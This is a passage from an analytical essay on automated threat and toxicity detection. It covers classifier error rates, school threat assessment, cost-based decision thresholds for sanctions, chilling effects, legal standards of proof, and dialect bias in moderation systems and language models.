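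Labellers can apply one definition consistently, but definitions differ between datasets, and a classifier learns whichever one its labellers used. None of these labels records whether the writer later acted.

### Can language models tell the difference?

Bruni and colleagues then tested several systems on their relabelled posts and about 6,000 synthetic examples. They separated explicit threats from implicit ones, which lack direct violent words and rely on metaphor or context.

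| System | Non-threats wrongly labelled as threats | Implicit threats recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Phi4 (14b) | 14% | 46% |
| Grok-3 | 17% | 61% |
| GPT-oss (20b) | 34% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 (70b) | 68% | 89% |

Every system that detected more implicit threats also raised more false alarms. Perspective raised almost no false alarms, but it detected only 22% of even the explicit threats.

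These false positive rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation, because nearly all the non-threats in the test were posts that some earlier dataset had labelled as threats or violence. These posts are closer to what a reviewer sees after a first classifier has picked out the alarming messages. Language models wrote most of the implicit threats, so the last column may not match performance on threats written by people. All the models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

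Later models still make some familiar mistakes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples in which at least one model marked mild idioms as unsafe, including "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day". Models also failed to flag some harmful text that lacked the usual wording of a threat.

More context can help a model recognize harmful messages, but it doesn't always. *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested three models on whether messages between people who know each other were harmful, a broader question than whether they were threats. All three did significantly better when they received the whole conversation instead of a single message, but they still scored only between 38 and 53 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Adding a history of the relationship had mixed effects. When that history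 was bad, two of the models did worse, possibly because they treated past conflict as a justification for harmful words. A school or platform that gives a model more background therefore needs to test whether the added information improves the verdicts.

Riedman compared how six language models and 245 police officers rated the severity of the same six invented school threats. The models' average ratings were within one point of the officers', and varied less. That consistency is useful if two students who write the same thing would otherwise be treated differently. But invented threats have no outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the officers or the models were right about who is dangerous.

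### Words as a reason to inquire

Threatening words can deserve attention even if they are not good predictors of violence, because they are often the earliest sign that anyone could act on. Before the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, a teacher found a drawing of a gun with the words "The thoughts won't stop help me" (Education Week, *Assessing Shooting Threats Is a Matter of Life or Death*, 2021). In 23 of the 35 cases that the Secret Service examined, at least one statement of intent or other threatening behaviour received no response. Chatbot companies may hold such signs too. OpenAI banned the account of the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada months before the attack.

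The Secret Service therefore recommends a low threshold for intervention, where intervention means finding out more and offering help. In a structured threat assessment, a team of school staff and others interviews the student, family, classmates and teachers, and checks for access to weapons. Many teams then classify the threat as transient, such as a joke or brief anger, or as substantive, meaning there is a continuing intention to hurt someone. They divide substantive threats into serious and very serious.

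This extra information separates the cases by risk. In the two large studies that Daviess reviews, students attempted an attack in 7–8% of transient cases, 22–33% of serious ones and 29–30% of very serious ones. Even after a full inquiry, about 70% of the students in the very serious category did not attempt an attack. The teams' interventions may have prevented some attacks, so the classifications could be more accurate than these figures suggest.

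Inquiry can also clear people who later attack. One attacker studied by the Secret Service had talked on a school bus about killing students, and 15 students reported him. The school interviewed him, his family, classmates and teachers, and an officer looked for weapons at his home and found only paintball guns. The team rated him 4 on a scale from 1 (high risk) to 5 (lowest risk), and he later attacked. CNA describes several other attackers whom teams had cleared months earlier and never reassessed, despite new concerns.

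Assessments can also lead to punishment. Daviess reports that police or courts took action in fewer than 2% of cases in two large studies, but that 43% of assessed students in a Virginia study and 26% in a Florida one received out-of-school suspensions. Peterson and colleagues suggest that leakage is often a cry for help, because the shooters who leaked were more likely to have been suicidal or in counselling. They warn that if schools punish students for it, the next student may say nothing.

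## How sure should a system be before a person is punished?

How sure a school, platform or police force needs to be depends on what it intends to do to the person. A 30% chance of violence, like that of students whose threats were rated very serious by assessors, is ample reason for a counsellor to see a student every week, but no court should convict anyone on that basis.

### The decision rule

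The calculation uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the person is a real case
- C, the cost of sanctioning an innocent person
- H, the harm of a missed case
- e, the chance that the sanction prevents that harm

If the person is innocent, which has probability 1 − p, the sanction does harm C. If the person is a real case, it saves eH on average. Acting does more good than harm when peH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

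act only if p > C / (C + eH)

Only the ratio of C to eH affects the result. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general threshold rule for machine learning from a table that assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes. Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which implies a threshold of 0.5 and is right only when both errors are equally bad. A bank, for example, can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would be much worse.

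Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he found in a published dataset on loan applicants. Here the starting point is leaving the person alone. A school that counts a prevented attack as a gain from acting and the same attack as a loss from not acting counts H twice. If the sanction also harms people who were dangerous, the school must subtract that harm from eH.

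### Does preventing a massacre justify any number of false alarms?

Suppose a school expels students for threats that would rarely have led to more than a scuffle, and C is ten times eH. The threshold is then 10/11, so the school must be about 91% sure before expelling a student.

H is far larger for a possible massacre. Suppose it is 10,000 times C and the sanction always works (e = 1). The threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, and the imaginary AI company from earlier could sanction everyone on its list of nine attackers and 1,000 innocent people. That would do 1,000C of harm to the innocent people and prevent 90,000C of harm from the attacks.

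But suppose the sanction prevents only one attack in a hundred. The threshold rises to 1 in 101, or 0.99%, which is above the list's precision of 0.89%. Sanctioning everyone on the list still does 1,000C of harm but now prevents only 900C. So the decision depends on e as well as on the size of the possible massacre, and e may well be low. OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, for example, did not prevent the shooting.

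Even if the sanction always worked, the company could not justify sanctioning everybody when only one user in 100,000 is an attacker. That would punish 99,999 innocent people for each attacker, and the rule allows only 10,000.

The ratio of H to C also changes with the sanction. Suppose C was the harm a police visit does to an innocent person, and an arrest does fifty times as much. H is then only 200 times the harm of an arrest. If arrests also prevented one attack in a hundred, the police would have to be 33% sure before arresting someone. An argument that justifies a visit may therefore fall far short of justifying an arrest.

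### How much evidence the threshold demands

How hard a threshold is to reach depends on the base rate. The likelihood ratio of the evidence has to be at least:

(C / eH) × (1 − π) / π

where π is again the base rate. The table uses a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Costs | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| C is ten times eH | 91% | about 1,000,000 |
| H is 10,000 times C, e = 1% | 1 in 101 | about 1,000 |
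| H is 10,000 times C, e = 1 | 1 in 10,001 | about 10 |

The company's classifier has a likelihood ratio of 900, which is why its list narrowly failed when e was 1%. To reach 91% certainty, the company needs other evidence that is more than a thousand times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent person. Each of the independent reviewers described earlier has a ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%). Multiplying the classifier's ratio by those of two reviewers gives about 290,000, which is still too low. A third reviewer raises it to about five million, which is enough. But three reviewers who read the same messages are unlikely to be independent, so in practice the company would need evidence from outside the text, such as a weapon or a witness.

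### What belongs in the costs

C includes lost income and contacts, arrest or detention, trauma, a lasting record, and the silence of others who hear about the case. H includes deaths and injuries, the grief of families, and the fear an attack leaves in a community. These harms are hard to compare in money, so some researchers have asked people to compare them directly.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents to imagine being jailed and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been to jail or been victims of crime.

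If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, C equals H, and the threshold is 50% even if jail always prevents the assault. In the highest-risk group of one widely used court tool, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them to avert one such offence. Rearrests miss some crimes, but the true rate would have to be twenty times the rearrest rate to reach the threshold. The survey leaves out costs to the state and to communities, which Stevenson and Mayson expect on both sides.

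Other surveys have found much less agreement. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, describes one about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. With correct outcomes left out, the rule above gives a threshold of 99% for the patients' answer and 12.5% for the doctors', so the choice of who sets a threshold largely determines what it will be. Jellema concludes that surveys cannot supply a social consensus on these costs because none exists.

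The value of e can also be measured, and it may be negative. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Patients are assigned to evaluating doctors roughly at random, and some doctors hospitalize far more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients who saw different doctors. Their results concern patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not.

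In those cases, hospitalization raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%. It raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Patients also lost work and earnings, and more of them ended up in homeless shelters, which may explain part of these increases. Over half of the people evaluated had worked in the previous year.

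The figures are averages over all judgment calls, so they do not separate patients who were already dangerous from patients whom the hospital stay made worse. Harm to the first group lowers e, and harm to the second raises C. If e is zero or below, no probability is high enough to justify the sanction as prevention. The study does not cover patients whom every doctor would hospitalize, and those patients may benefit. But hospitalizing a person whom police bring in over an ambiguous message may well be a judgment call.

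Jail may have similar effects. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024), a review for a campaign group, cites evidence that even one day in jail disrupts people's ability to work and makes them more likely to offend or miss court than if they had been released.

### The silence of other people

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or avoid lawful searches because they fear the consequences. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues tested for this effect in 827 Swiss internet users over six weeks. Every three days, participants read a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. In a random 70% of cases, both mentioned the collection of people's data. For example, one control article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the other version covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

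After reading about data collection, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information and by 23% for disclosing something personal. These are small effects from brief reminders. People who saw more reminders were not consistently less comfortable than people who saw fewer, so the experiment is weak evidence that people would keep quiet over the long term.

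Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured silence more directly by counting unanswered questions. Among 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, a reminder that the government could monitor online activity cut answers to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Assuring participants that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference, which suggests a promise of privacy may not undo the effect.

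The reported effect is much larger among American students. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey summary by the Center for Democracy & Technology, about half of students were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew the school was monitoring them. The share was above six in ten among students with a learning difference or physical disability. Students may say they hold back more than they do, so these figures are not directly comparable with the experiments.

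Some studies find little or no self-censorship. Festic and colleagues list a study of a German law against online hate speech, which found that platforms deleted slightly more comments after the law, but that the number and tone of comments showed no sign of self-censorship. They also list a study which found that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. None of these studies tested what people do when a classifier's flag could lead to a police visit.

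When monitoring makes people silence themselves, most of the harm comes from running the system, wherever the threshold is set, so it should be weighed against everything the system prevents. A student who stops writing about her depression because the school reads everything has lost something even if the software never flags her, and raising the threshold may not lead her to start again if she doesn't know what the threshold is.

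Silence can also make people less safe. After the *Tarasoff* ruling in California, many American states required therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and in different forms, and found that mandatory duties to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. This is only one study comparing states, and therapy differs from using a chatbot or a school account. Still, it gives some support to Peterson and colleagues' worry that a student who sees another punished for a cry for help will keep quiet.

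### Blackstone's ratio and legal standards of proof

Livermore and colleagues appealed to the preference for freeing ten guilty people over making one innocent person suffer, which goes back to William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for a conviction is 91%. Kaplan made this calculation in 1967, as Jellema recounts, and most estimates of "beyond a reasonable doubt" lie between 90% and 99%. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, which fits the rule if mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

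The probability of guilt needed to convict depends on the value of correct verdicts as well as on Blackstone's ratio. One legal scholar whom Jellema discusses gives a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. Convicting an innocent person rather than acquitting him then loses 10, while convicting a guilty person rather than acquitting him gains 2. The threshold is therefore 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values that also make a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

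The mix of errors a threshold produces depends on who comes before the court and how good the evidence is, just as precision depends on the base rate. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) corrects the common misunderstanding that a 91% threshold produces ten false acquittals for every false conviction. Suppose 100 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty on the evidence. A court with a 91% threshold convicts them all, so on average it convicts five innocent people and acquits nobody who is guilty.

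Some legal scholars reject the use of numbers altogether. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, argue that courts should and mostly do ask which side's story best explains all the evidence, and so look for the truth instead of "a statistical surrogate". *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* discusses a related puzzle, the "Proof Paradox", about whether a high probability is enough. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. Anyone picked at random is 95% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet most people would think it wrong to convict him on that figure alone, because it includes no evidence specific to him. A flag based on how people like the writer usually behave is open to the same objection.

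*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) also criticises the ratio. Blackstone's principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, which was a good reason for a high C but doesn't apply to most sentences now. The article adds that the principle affects the whole justice system as well as single verdicts, and might leave innocent defendants worse off. The public doesn't clearly share Blackstone's view either. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% of more than 12,000 Americans surveyed considered convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad. Mock jurors who thought so were more likely to convict, even when a defence lawyer reminded them of Blackstone's principle.

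Jellema's worked example shows how easily the inputs can be adjusted. An imaginary law lets a court detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent another offence. Jellema first assumes that missing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10%. He finds this far too low, revises the ratio so that a miss is only slightly worse, and arrives at about 50%. A critic could say that he chose the threshold first and then picked weights to fit it. Jellema defends this back-and-forth on the grounds that it brings the assumptions into the open, where others can dispute them.

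The objections to numbers are strongest for criminal trials, where a jury hears competing accounts of a past event. They apply less to the operator of a speech classifier, who has already chosen a number. A platform that bans people at a score of 0.7 has taken a position on C and eH, even if nobody wrote it down. If the score is a calibrated probability, the platform is treating a wrongful ban as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed case that a ban would have dealt with.

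### Who pays for each mistake

Institutions do not bear all the costs in the rule. If a school ignores a flag and a student attacks, parents, journalists and lawyers will blame the school. If it acts on a false alarm, most of the cost falls on one family. Suppose C is ten times eH, so the threshold should be 91%. If the school bears only a hundredth of C but all of eH, the best threshold for the school itself is 9%.

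The two mistakes also differ in how visible they are. An attack after a missed warning is public, but when nothing happens after a needless sanction, staff may think the sanction worked. They therefore have a strong reason to lower the threshold after an attack and little reason to raise it after a false alarm. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI changed its criteria for referring users to the police. Some zero-tolerance school laws fix the penalty for a threat no matter how unlikely it is that the student meant it.

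Psychiatrists have faced this question for longer. According to an article on MDedge, a medical news site, they err on the side of caution and accept many unnecessary hospitalizations because a missed case can end in death. The law can also encourage caution. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) reports that a therapist in that state who warns both the potential victim and the police gains immunity from liability. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous may protect the victim in another way, but can then be sued for negligence. Therapists therefore have a legal incentive to warn even when another choice would be safer for the victim.

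There is also some pressure not to act. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who was held liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a warning. Platforms lose business when they ban paying users, so they may set the threshold too high for ordinary insults. But for rare, terrible events, the blame for a miss is likely to outweigh both the liability and the lost business.

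### Several thresholds for one score

An institution can use the same probability estimate for every response and set a separate threshold for each one. Elkan recommends a similar separation, in which the classifier estimates the probability from the data as they are and the costs are applied afterwards. The classifier then doesn't have to be retrained when the costs change.

The next table uses invented values for harm, on a scale where a short talk with a counsellor does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person. H is 10,000, and the three responses prevent 4%, 10% and 20% of attacks.

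| Response | C | eH | Better than doing nothing if p exceeds | Better than the next milder response if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with a counsellor | 1 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Police visit | 200 | 1,000 | 17% | 25% |
| Arrest | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% | 83% |

The last column matters most, because a harsher response is justified only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra harm it does. The company's original list has a precision of 0.9%, which justifies only a talk with a counsellor. After one independent review, precision is 14%, and a talk is still the best choice. After two reviews, it is 74%, which justifies a police visit. At that precision, an arrest would also be better than doing nothing, but worse than the visit.

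Evidence from platforms gives some support to graded responses. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, a 2026 paper on how platforms can combine different measures, reviews earlier research and finds that no single measure works for all users. It notes, for instance, that restrictions and bans on Reddit can reduce harm but may also move the behaviour elsewhere. Mild measures also have limits. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which filtering offensive content did not change how users behaved. Hiding a post can spare its readers, but a platform should not count on it to change the writer's behaviour.

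A low threshold is also defensible only if the response stays mild. A threshold of 0.25% allows the company to send 400 innocent people to a counsellor for every attacker. If each talk leaves a note on file that makes later reviewers more suspicious, and the note raises the harm of a talk from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to 2.4%. The company could then no longer justify sending the people on its original list to a counsellor.

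## Whose speech is wrongly flagged, and can that be fixed?

A threshold treats two people alike only if the same score means the same thing for both. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's scores for two versions of a harmless remark. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, where "his ass" can stand for "him". A platform with a threshold of 70% would flag only the person who wrote the second.

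Spelling alone can sometimes raise a toxicity score. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24, and that of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rose from 0.03 to 0.76. A version of Detoxify designed to be less biased went from 0.02 to 0.53.

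### How a classifier learns to mistake a dialect for abuse

The problem starts with the keyword searches researchers use to collect examples, because some keywords are words that Black Americans use among themselves. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a reclaimed form of a racial slur in about 2.25% of tweets by people who write mostly in African American English (AAE), compared with 0.15% of those by people who write mostly in white-aligned English (language typical of white Americans). A search for that word therefore collects a lot of AAE.

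Labellers then mark most of that AAE as toxic. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, counted the labels in two popular collections of tweets. In the first, labellers had marked 98% of the AAE tweets and 80% of the other tweets as toxic. In the second, they had marked 84% and 26%. The first collection has almost no AAE tweets labelled non-toxic, so a model trained on it can match the labels very well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

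These labels might be correct, since keyword searches do turn up abuse. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. When workers saw only the text of an AAE tweet, they answered that it could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. The workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. But the experiment shows that the labels depend on what labellers are told about the speaker.

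Labels also depend on what labellers believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as racist, while the labellers' own race made no difference. Hiring a racially mixed group of labellers may therefore not be enough. The paper suggests recruiting AAE speakers, or people who understand that the dialect is not toxic in itself.

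Words that name a group cause a similar problem. People who abuse gay men often use the word "gay", so it is more common in abusive training examples than in harmless ones. According to Davidson and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues (2018) found high Perspective scores for harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" and traced them to this imbalance.

### What the first audits found

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two collections and measured both classifiers' false positive rates. Among tweets that the labellers had marked as inoffensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. It was still more accurate on AAE tweets overall (94.3% against 87.5%), because the labellers had marked nearly all of them as offensive and the classifier usually agreed. A vendor who published only accuracy by group could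 make this classifier look better for AAE speakers than for anyone else.

The 46.3% is based on a small number of tweets because few AAE tweets in that collection had a harmless label. The second collection has more such tweets and shows a similar gap, with 26.0% of AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones.

Davidson and colleagues avoided relying on labels in the test data. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who write mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by people who write mostly in white-aligned English. The table gives one label from each dataset.

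| Label the classifier assigned | Tweets by AAE writers | Tweets by white-aligned writers |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Abusive language | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Sexism, learned from researchers' labels | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Sexism, learned from activists' labels | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Recruiting feminist and anti-racist activists as labellers did not remove the gap. Only one label, racism in one of the datasets, was more common for white-aligned writers, and it was very rare for both groups (0.3% for white-aligned writers and 0.1% for the other group).

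These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had checked which of the tweets were abusive. One group might write more abuse. Davidson and colleagues expected the opposite for racism and hate speech, since white Americans often direct both at Black Americans. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap shrank in most cases but persisted.

Other groups are also wrongly flagged for language that outsiders find rude. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used a popular toxicity service to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults as a friendly way of preparing one another for hostility, and the software scored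 the insults without that context.

HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes hateful and harmless sentences that share a word, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". According to Sabadin and colleagues, Röttger's team tested four systems, two of them commercial. All four classified most of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracies between about 18% and 40%, and the commercial systems did worst. The same systems almost never flagged harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If they are right, better training examples could fix much of the problem.

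### Do language models have the same problem?

A language model can link a dialect to bad character even without training on toxicity labels. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied this in several models, which Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists as GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5. The models produced words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent" when asked about Black people, as Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, but words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive" when the input used AAE without mentioning race.

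UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that training on human feedback had reduced openly racist output but not dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the gap between overt racism and dialect bias was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had such training. An auditor who asked one of these models for its opinion of Black people would therefore have found little wrong. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

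The feedback process may contribute to the problem. Developers use reward models, which predict what people would prefer, to score a chatbot's answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American language than on white mainstream English, and often gave the African American version a lower score. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar prejudice outside English. One model typically described speakers of standard German with words such as "diligent" and "well-prepared", and dialect speakers with words such as "rush" and "informal".

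When a school or police force looks for threats, errors in detecting emotion may matter more than errors in detecting rudeness. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested software that detects emotions in text. One classifier's false positive rate was 25% on posts with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60% on posts with many. On AAE, the best-performing models falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often. A school that treats detected anger as a warning sign would wrongly suspect students who write in AAE more often than other students.

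Some tests have found smaller differences. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small language models on 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. Accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by only about four percentage points on average. But the models agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time, so they were unreliable even though their accuracy varied little by dialect. Software also generated most of the dialect text, which may be less varied than what people write.

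Whether a filter flags dialect too often or too rarely depends on the product. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 requests in five English dialects, and the study compared each filter's decisions on the rewrites with its decisions on the standard English originals.

| | Standard American English | AAE | Jamaican English |
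|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T, an open-source filter | 15.6% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests recognised by OpenAI's moderation tool | 30.0% | 26.9% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T did worst on Chicano English, flagging 43.8% of the harmless requests. When Kim and colleagues instead added random typos to the original requests, enough to change the text about as much as the dialect did, NSFW-T's false positive rate barely moved, so the filter was not simply reacting to unfamiliar text. OpenAI's tool flagged only about 0.2% of harmless requests in any variety, but it missed more of the harmful ones in four of the five dialects. One product might therefore wrongly block dialect speakers while another protects them less.

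### Five systems in eleven languages

The broadest recent test of both kinds of error is the one by Sabadin and colleagues, from October 2026. They ran five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version:

- a list of offensive words
- a conventional toxicity classifier
- Qwen3Guard in a small and a larger size
- PolyGuard, a guard model trained for seventeen languages

One test set contained harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, such as ones quoting an insult to object to it. The other contained hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless sentences flagged and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

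| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list produces no false flags in Hindi, but only because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text and never match it. An audit that counted only false flags would rank Hindi speakers as the best treated. PolyGuard has higher rates of both false flags and misses in Arabic than in English.

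Sabadin and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well each system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a low score reflects a failure to distinguish the two kinds of sentence rather than a badly chosen threshold. They compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of two shares: the hateful sentences a person judges correctly and the harmless ones. The systems fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

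More capable models improved accuracy in most languages but did little for the two worst-served. In the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, even though PolyGuard's training had included both languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on the same sentences, so it was possible to judge them.

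Some gaps between languages would appear by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and the test used 100 sentences for each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues estimated how large a gap to expect by chance, and for the two larger guard models, the differences in false flags were no larger than that. The differences in missed hate were much larger. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap was 69 points, compared with the 24 expected by chance.

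The false positive rates in the table would be far lower in ordinary conversation, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be confusing. The guard models were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots. But none of the eleven languages is among those with the least training data, so speakers of smaller languages may fare worse.

Sabadin and Harding are executives of Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises the company. They argue that systems should classify messages by what they do rather than which words they contain. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is dangerous from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. Tuteliq has an interest in this approach, and they acknowledge that their experiment does not test whether it works better. Their finding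 that existing systems fall short is better supported, because they used public test sentences and openly licensed models, and released their code and results.

### What repairs have achieved

Changing the threshold for everyone does not remove the bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) illustrates this using a teaching tool with a sensitivity slider. At every setting, the model silences one group more than the other for saying the same thing. Engineers have therefore tried to change the model or its training data.

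Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training. One part of their system turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a second uses the numbers to classify the tweet as abusive or not, and a third uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the first part so that the second succeeds and the third fails, which removes some of the information about dialect. On one dataset, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the other, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, since 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set were labelled toxic, leaving very few non-toxic ones for measuring improvement.

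Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared automatic methods for reducing bias with correcting the labels in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). The most successful automatic method trained the classifier only on the third of the examples that were hardest to classify. To correct labels, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

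The next table gives their results. The last two columns come from tweets by people who had stated their own race.

| Training data | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged tweets, Black authors | Flagged tweets, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest third reduced false flags on AAE, but Black authors' tweets were then flagged 1.84 times as often as white authors' tweets, up slightly from 1.74. Correcting labels reduced the ratio to 1.53 and lowered a score that combines precision and sensitivity by less than one point. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless warn against using their rewriting method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE. They recommend human translators and labellers who know the dialect.

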